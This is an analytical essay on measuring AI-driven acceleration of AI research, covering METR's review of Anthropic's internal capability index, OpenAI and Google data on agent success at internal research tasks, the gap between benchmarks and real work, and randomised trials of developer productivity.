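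The comparison period falls almost entirely after the acceleration that Epoch AI found in 2024, so this would be a further speed-up. But METR used a different scale, AECI, which is Anthropic's own version of the index and combines public and internal benchmarks. *Over eight months of progress in two* notes that AECI scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports outside estimates that put Anthropic's Claude Mythos on the existing trend of the public index.

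The public index shows no second doubling either. From Gemini 3 Pro to GPT-6 Astra, it rose 13 points in nine and a half months, or about 16 points a year, close to the rate since 2024. METR's result could still hold, because the public index leaves out unreleased models and tracks the best model from any company. One company can speed up without changing the pace of the overall record, especially if it started from behind. METR notes that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent acceleration look too large. It also warns that AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers.

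Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimates, again with much uncertainty, that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. On the simplest reading, Anthropic's rate rose from 1 to 1.9, and AI accounts for about 0.7 of that 0.9 increase, so the rate would have been about 1.2 without it.

Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says users of the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive on average, in informal polls and interviews. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. People answered them quickly, and speeding up one employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. If AI makes half of a researcher's work 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the researcher finishes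 only about 1.8 times as fast.

### What the redactions hide

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would help other developers speed up too.

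Because METR published that graph, outsiders can examine the rise in AECI, but they mostly have to trust METR about its causes. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

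The main rival explanation is that Anthropic spent more. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but a company can also spend on researchers, experiments and data. dprkay (2026), a pseudonymous user of the forum LessWrong, points out in a comment, *dprkay's Shortform*, that two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned hiring, one of them as the biggest factor. Another favoured an explanation that Anthropic redacted, disclosing only that it didn't involve AI.

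Spending on AI systems is harder to classify. According to dprkay's reading of a company graph, the heaviest-spending tenth of OpenAI's researchers each used at least $7,500 worth of AI output a day by mid-August 2026, about twice as much as five weeks earlier. If Anthropic did something similar, AI caused part of its acceleration, but the acceleration also depended on rapidly growing spending. A forecaster who extends the trend then has to estimate how many more times the company can afford to double that spending. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months from algorithms, compute or data, though it wasn't confident about this.

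### How the choice of models changes the slope

The estimate of 1.9 also depends on which models are included. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of about 1.7 times in the system card for Haiku 5.5, and the figure rose to 1.9 when METR added newer unreleased models. Three of these, which the report calls Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October 2026. The newsletter thezvi observes that the public models alone could also fit a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change in the rate of progress, but that the newer internal models don't fit this explanation.

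The forecast depends on whether Mythos was a one-off jump or part of a faster trend. METR's line rises by about 29 points a year after October 2025, which implies a rate of about 15 before then. If Mythos was a one-off jump, progress should since have returned to about 15 points a year. If the faster trend is real, the next year should bring about 29 points, with a range of 23 to 43 based on METR's interval.

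dprkay had an AI model redraw METR's graph in several ways. A jump at Mythos followed by a steeper line fitted well, with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. Starting the steeper line ten weeks later, to allow time for Mythos to affect research, gave 1.69. Without the Mythos models, the line for the others rose by 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. Those two lines would soon cross, so they can't both continue, and the smaller models may just be catching up by learning from the output of Mythos.

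These are informal fits to a few points with large error bars, and dprkay doesn't rule out that the pattern is noise. The fits are consistent with METR's conclusion that a jump alone isn't enough, but they make the exact size of the acceleration doubtful. If Anthropic releases Models 2 to 4, Epoch AI can score them on public benchmarks, which will show more clearly how much of the steeper line comes from Anthropic's choice of tests.

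## AI success on real research tasks inside OpenAI and Google

In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Google published figures on how often AI agents succeed at tasks that the companies' own researchers give them. Such figures can test whether agents with higher benchmark scores also do better at real work. At OpenAI, the success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October. But the technology writer Ramez Naam estimates that the tasks agents complete reliably are dozens of times shorter than benchmark trends suggest.

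### From work sessions to a success rate

OpenAI published its first figures in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 6, 2026) and an update in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 18, 2026). The tasks come from researchers' everyday use of coding agents. OpenAI counts as a "researcher" anyone in its research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

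For the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether the agents had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have taken, whereas METR timed people on most of the tasks behind its time horizon. OpenAI included only tasks whose outcome it could find, and left out cases where the classifier was uncertain and data points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

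Leaving out the uncertain cases can make the reported success rate differ substantially from the true one. If 40 out of 100 sessions clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are uncertain, the reported rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anything from 40% to 60%.

The November report gives these estimates:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
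| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI says agents achieved the October successes on two-to-four-hour tasks without human help. The September report also counted successes with human help, and a person stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI also changed its method between the reports, so a forecaster shouldn't join the two series into one trend.

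### Monitoring is easier than building

Success varies widely with the kind of work. The figures below come from the November report, TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* and iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some rows are broad categories and others are single activities, so they may overlap.

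| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

With differences this large, the overall success rate can rise even if the agents don't improve. Suppose researchers delegate only two kinds of task, and agents' success rates stay at 79% for monitoring and 25% for serving code. If monitoring grows from 20% to 60% of the tasks, the overall rate rises from 36% to 57%. OpenAI warns that part of its increase may come from such changes in what researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación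 sin ayuda humana* (2026).

Only a very large shift could produce the whole increase, though, and it would have to occur among both the shorter and the longer tasks. Changes in what researchers delegate can also hide progress. In September, OpenAI reported that researchers were handing over more high-level and longer tasks than before. If they also gave agents harder tasks of the same length, the success rate rose less than the agents' ability did.

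Higher spending may also have contributed to the success rate. At OpenAI's list prices, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of agent output a day in mid-August and $2,400 worth in October. If some of the increase went to more attempts or longer reasoning on each task, the success rate reflects the extra spending as well as better models.

### Google's nine minutes

Google released a similar chart with its model Gemini 4 Argon, but it covers only one period. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses the chart to report that agents at Google succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes. One period gives no growth rate, so the chart can't show whether real work is catching up with benchmarks or falling behind.

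Google's safety report for the model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), concludes that AI is automating some components of the company's AI research, with people still involved, but is not significantly accelerating that research from end to end. Both conclusions fit a short 80% horizon, but they depend on Google's judgment of what counts as significant. thezvi complains in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the safety report often gives scores without enough information to interpret them.

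### Checking Naam's comparison

For OpenAI, Naam puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes. He then estimates what METR's benchmark would give for comparable models and gets lengths 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's:

16 minutes × 33 = 528 minutes, or about 9 hours

9 minutes × 41 = 369 minutes, or about 6 hours

These benchmark lengths are extrapolations. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart that Naam shows is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. To estimate longer horizons, he uses a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If a model's index is five points too high for this purpose, perhaps because its developer trained it heavily on benchmark-like tasks, the estimated gap is twice as large as it should be.

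The 16 minutes is also an adjusted figure, because Naam raised OpenAI's result to allow for errors in the agents' tools and for ambiguous or impossible requests. He says the uncertainty in this adjustment hardly affects his conclusions, but the 80% horizon is very sensitive to such failures. If a fifth of all requests were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed only 80% of the time.

A rough calculation from OpenAI's two published rows shows how much this can matter. It assumes task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of the two ranges, and draws a logistic curve like METR's through the two points. The second and third rows of the table below use success rates divided by the share of requests that were possible.

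| Impossible requests (assumed) | 50% horizon, March to October | 80% horizon, March to October |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51 to 133 minutes | 13 to 16 minutes |
| 10% | 60 to 181 minutes | 15 to 26 minutes |
| 20% | 72 to 248 minutes | 19 to 44 minutes |

In the first row, the 50% horizon grows 2.6-fold in seven months, a doubling time of 5 months, while the 80% horizon grows only 1.3-fold, a doubling time of 19 months. Both results come from the same four percentages, so forecasters who do the arithmetic correctly could still disagree about whether progress is steep or nearly flat.

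The two horizons diverge because the curve relating success to task length became less steep. In March, the odds of success halved each time task length doubled, but in October they fell by only 37%. The agents had improved more on long tasks than on short ones. Requiring 80% success therefore changes the slope of the trend line in OpenAI's records as well as lowering it, while on METR's benchmark it mostly just lowers the line, as Marcus notes in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*.

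Impossible requests would produce this pattern. They fail whatever their length, so as agents improve, they make up a growing share of the remaining failures on short tasks. If 20% of requests are impossible, the 80% horizon in the last row of the table grows 2.3-fold, almost as fast as the unadjusted 50% horizon. Adjusting for such requests can therefore change the growth rate as well as the level, and Naam's conclusion about slow growth depends on the adjustment more than he suggests.

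The 80% figures in the table are also extrapolated far below the shortest tasks used to calculate them. If October's success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon in the first row would have been 28 minutes. At 38%, it would have been about 7 minutes. OpenAI also published results for other task lengths, which should make Naam's estimate less sensitive to such changes than the first row's. The first row matches his 16 minutes partly by coincidence, since it includes no adjustment.

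### Whose time, and what kind of request

Part of the gap comes from measuring human time differently. METR's times come from people new to the project, and Naam accepts that an expert might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates describe such an expert, a tenfold correction would reduce OpenAI's gap from 33-fold to 3.3-fold. The same correction would reduce Google's from 41-fold to 4.1-fold. Naam replies, correctly, that the gaps are much larger than tenfold, but a remaining three- or fourfold gap would be far less striking than his headline figures.

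The correction may not fully apply, because OpenAI describes its measure only as the estimated time a human would take. If that estimate is for an ordinary programmer who is new to the code, it is already close to METR's measure, and something else would have to explain most of the gap.

Real requests are probably harder than benchmark tasks of the same length. Lee points out that workplace tasks often depend on other tasks and people, that it may be unclear what needs doing, and that the goal can change along the way. For example, a researcher might ask an agent to find out why a training run became unstable, when the cause is an undocumented decision that another team made the week before.

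Whether such a request should count against the agent depends on what is being forecast. It makes sense to exclude requests that nobody could have fulfilled when comparing the agent's technical skill with a benchmark score. But a forecast of whether the agent can replace a colleague should include requests that were merely ambiguous, because a good colleague would ask what the researcher meant. It would also help to know how often people succeed at the same requests. If experienced engineers completed only 85% of them as written, an 80% success rate would be close to human performance.

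### A constant gap and a widening one

Even a large gap makes little difference to a long-range forecast if it stays the same size and growth is exponential. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. At the two rates that METR has reported for its benchmark, closing it would take this long:

5 × 89 days = 445 days, or about 15 months

5 × 196 days = 980 days, or about 2.7 years

Someone who expected agents to do a month of reliable research work in 2027 would then have to wait until 2028 or 2029. That is a substantial delay for a company or a government, but overall growth would still be rapid.

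A widening gap is much more damaging. If the benchmark horizon doubles every 4 months, it grows eightfold in a year. If the horizon on real work doubles every 19 months, as in the unadjusted calculation at 80%, it grows only 1.5-fold in that year, and the gap widens from 33-fold to about 170-fold. If the real-work horizon instead doubles every 5 months, as at 50%, the gap grows by only about half. In the 19-month case, a forecast based on benchmarks gets worse so quickly that no fixed correction could make it accurate.

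Naam argues that the gap between benchmark results and reliable work is widening. He finds that at 80% success, OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or the scenario *AI 2027* would predict. If that holds for several years, it will be the strongest argument against benchmark forecasts. But even a four-month doubling time predicts only one doubling over that period, and an error of three percentage points in a single success rate can almost double or halve an 80% horizon. OpenAI's records are good evidence that reliable work lags behind benchmark results, but so far only weak evidence that the lag is growing.

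Commentators have drawn opposite conclusions. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania cites Naam's chart to argue against inferring very short timelines from trends in METR's horizon and the Epoch index. Around the same time, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi saw a substantial chance of superintelligence in 2027 and thought people were right to shorten their timelines after METR's report on Anthropic.

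### What randomised trials found

Success rates don't show how much time agents save. An agent may complete a two-hour task that the researcher then spends two hours checking, or it may fail and waste only five minutes of the researcher's time. METR therefore measured developers' working time directly in randomised trials.

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of about five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from those projects, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI use on each one. The programmers had expected AI to shorten their work by 24%, but the tasks took 19% longer with it (95% interval about 2% to 39%). Afterwards, they still believed AI had made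 them about 20% faster.

Because the assignment was random, this is good evidence about those programmers and the tools of early 2025. It is weak evidence about newcomers to a project, who have more to gain from a tool that can explain the code, and it was a poor guide to later models.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the first trial took 18% less time on tasks with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so the raw results alone don't establish a speed-up.

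METR's *Progress Report* (2026) nevertheless judges that the newer models speed up developers materially and that the true effect was probably larger than the raw data indicate. Some developers refused to take part, or kept tasks out of the trial, because they didn't want to risk working without AI on tasks where they expected it to help. Suppose AI halves the time for five of a developer's ten equally long tasks and makes no difference to the rest. The average saving is 25%, but if she keeps three of the tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the measured saving falls to 14%.

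Many developers had also begun to run several agents at once, so it was no longer clear how much time they spent on each task. METR now considers this trial design unreliable. The problem would be worse at OpenAI, where by mid-October more than two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents simultaneously at their daily peak.

The programmers in METR's first trial were wrong about whether AI had helped them at all, which is also a reason to be cautious about surveys. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer who has a model from 2024. In another survey, of 101 employees, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months. These answers show that researchers value the agents highly, but they don't measure time saved.

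### From completed tasks to faster research

The amount of work OpenAI's agents do has grown even faster than their success rate. In mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that this figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. For example, ten agents that each spend a workday on the same failed idea add ten workdays to the total.

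Some evidence is closer to a measure of research output. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any month since records began in January 2025, although the company also had much more computing power. On OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index, its models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's own estimate of 14 points a year for the best models since late 2024. The two figures cover different periods and use different versions of the index, but they provide no evidence that a doubled success rate has doubled the pace of progress.

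OpenAI plausibly attributes this to the tasks agents do badly, which increasingly limit how fast everything else can go. Choosing what to work on is probably one of those tasks. OpenAI's researchers told the company that people had come up with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some pre-training researchers described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. These are only a few recollections, but they concern a part of research that the success rates barely cover.

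### Companies that grade themselves

OpenAI and Google chose the tasks, the classifiers and which figures to publish, and outsiders can't inspect the underlying sessions. A company may prefer to report large gains if it wants investors, or to stress that people are still in charge if it expects regulation. In September, OpenAI used its own measurements to declare that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", though it calls those measurements preliminary.

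Two conclusions hardly depend on the exact percentages. Agents now complete a good share of multi-hour tasks that nobody wrote as a test, so the gains of recent years aren't confined to benchmarks. Agents also fail much more often than one would expect from their benchmark horizons, and a company trying to impress people would have had little reason to invent that result. The growth rate is far less certain, because better agents, different requests and higher spending all affect it.

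OpenAI could separate these causes by saving a few hundred of the requests that researchers made in March, along with the code as it was then, and giving them to each new model with the same budget. Outside engineers could judge the results and complete some of the tasks themselves, which would provide the missing human times and success rates. The requests would gradually become a benchmark, with the usual risk of contamination, but the tasks would come from researchers' actual work.
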